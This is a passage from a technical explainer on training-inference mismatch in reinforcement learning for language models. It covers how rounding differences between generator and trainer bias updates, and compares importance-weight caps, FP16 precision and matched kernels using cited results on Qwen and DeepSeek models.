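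0.51 × 0.50 − 0.49 × 0.50 = 0.01

The weight now drifts towards the first token, and nothing pulls it back because both tokens earn the same reward. More data doesn't help, because the drift comes from a steady bias rather than zero-mean noise.

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) gives the cleanest evidence that this mismatch can ruin training. It compares two runs that trained a 30-billion-weight Qwen model on mathematics problems. One run used a standard generator, and the other used a generator built to match the trainer's token probabilities to the last bit. The standard run improved until step 280. After that, its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255, and its reward on separate competition problems fell from 0.293 to 0.067. The matched run kept improving and reached 0.753 and 0.534 on the same two measures.

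The training is ruined by the mismatch between the two programs' results rather than by rounding alone, since both programs still round their results in the matched run. The mismatch biases the updates, and the altered model then generates the next batch of training text. At this point, error amplification is no longer compatible with stable training.

The usual warning signs can come late. The researchers also trained a 1.7-billion-weight model with GRPO, a common method that makes several updates from each batch of answers and therefore needs to know how likely each token was before the first update. In a version where the trainer recalculated these probabilities, the reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 in the first 650 steps, partly recovered, and collapsed to nearly zero after step 1,665. Yet during the first 700 steps, the standard estimates of how far each update moved the model stayed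 close to those of the matched run, whose reward remained around 0.93. The average disagreement between the programs is also a poor guide, because it can be small even when the probabilities of a few tokens in a batch differ by a factor of nearly three.

When training used the generator's own record of the earlier probabilities, the reward still fell to about 0.4, though it didn't collapse to zero. This is probably because the gradients still come from the trainer, so an update can improve the trainer's version of the model without improving the generator's. In a short check on school mathematics problems, 17.3 per cent of token probabilities moved in the opposite direction to their advantage, compared with none when the programs were matched.

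### Weights, precision and matched kernels

Importance weighting corrects the bias by multiplying each token's update by the trainer's probability divided by the generator's. In the example above, the weights are 0.50/0.51 for the first token and 0.50/0.49 for the second, and the average push returns to zero. Thinking Machines Lab found that this correction was enough to keep an 8-billion-parameter model training smoothly on mathematics problems. Without it, the loss spiked around step 318 and the reward collapsed.

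Exact weights are unbiased for each token but can be very noisy. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, show that the weight is

k = p + (1 − p)e^ε

where p is the trainer's probability for the token and ε is the difference between the two programs' log-odds. If ε = 2, a token with p = 0.99 gets a weight of 1.06, while one with p = 0.01 gets a weight of 7.3. Large values of ε are more common in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many sub-networks. A rounding error can change which sub-networks a token goes to, and the two programs' results then differ by much more than the original error. In one such model, rare large weights raised the theoretical limit on the gradient's squared error more than twentyfold.

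Yu and colleagues therefore cap the weight at about 1 + 2.3(1 − p), which limits ε to roughly the same value for nearly all tokens. They compared this cap with other corrections on three mixture-of-experts models. The table gives the average percentage accuracy on five mathematics tests over three training seeds.

| Correction | Qwen1.5-MoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
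| None | 31.0 | 35.8 | 68.3 |
| Exact weights | 32.5 | 35.5 | 68.7 |
| Weights with a fixed cap | 31.4 | 36.0 | 69.1 |
| Weights with a cap that depends on p | 34.8 | 37.2 | 69.9 |
| FP16 instead of BF16 | 31.0 | 36.1 | 68.5 |

The cap that depends on p performed best on all three models, but the experiments used only three seeds, and on DeepSeek-V2-Lite its lead over no correction is not much larger than the variation between seeds. A badly chosen cap can also do more harm than the mismatch. On Qwen1.5-MoE, a fixed cap of 1.13 reduced accuracy to 8.9 per cent, below the 28.9 per cent the model scored before reinforcement learning.

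The last row of the table tests higher precision, the remedy proposed in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025). FP16 uses 16 bits, like BF16, and its rounding errors are eight times smaller, but it covers a narrower range of numbers. The gains here were at most 0.3 points, within the variation between seeds. The test is only partial because none of the uncorrected averages fell below the original model's, so there was no collapse for FP16 to prevent. Mixture-of-experts models are also a hard case because smaller rounding errors change the choice of sub-networks less often, but each change can still have a large effect. Another remedy, routing replay, makes the trainer reuse the generator's choices.

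Matched kernels have the strongest support, since they remove the disagreement at its source. Thinking Machines Lab also trained its model with matched programs, and the reward rose smoothly without importance weights. The main drawback is slower text generation. Corrections can work nearly as well without slowing generation, at least in the GRPO experiments with the 1.7-billion-weight model. When the researchers capped the importance weights of individual tokens and discarded whole answers on which the two programs disagreed too much, the reward closely followed the matched run's. However, they had a matched run to compare with when judging the thresholds, and most users don't.

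Matched kernels are therefore also useful for diagnosis. If a run collapses, its operators can use them to repeat the part of training just before the collapse. If the reward still falls, the cause is probably something other than mismatched kernels, such as the learning rate or a flawed reward. LMSYS also made the gradient computation deterministic, and two independent training runs of an 8-billion-weight model then produced identical curves. This reproducibility provides the control that a spawn-and-perturb experiment in reinforcement learning needs.
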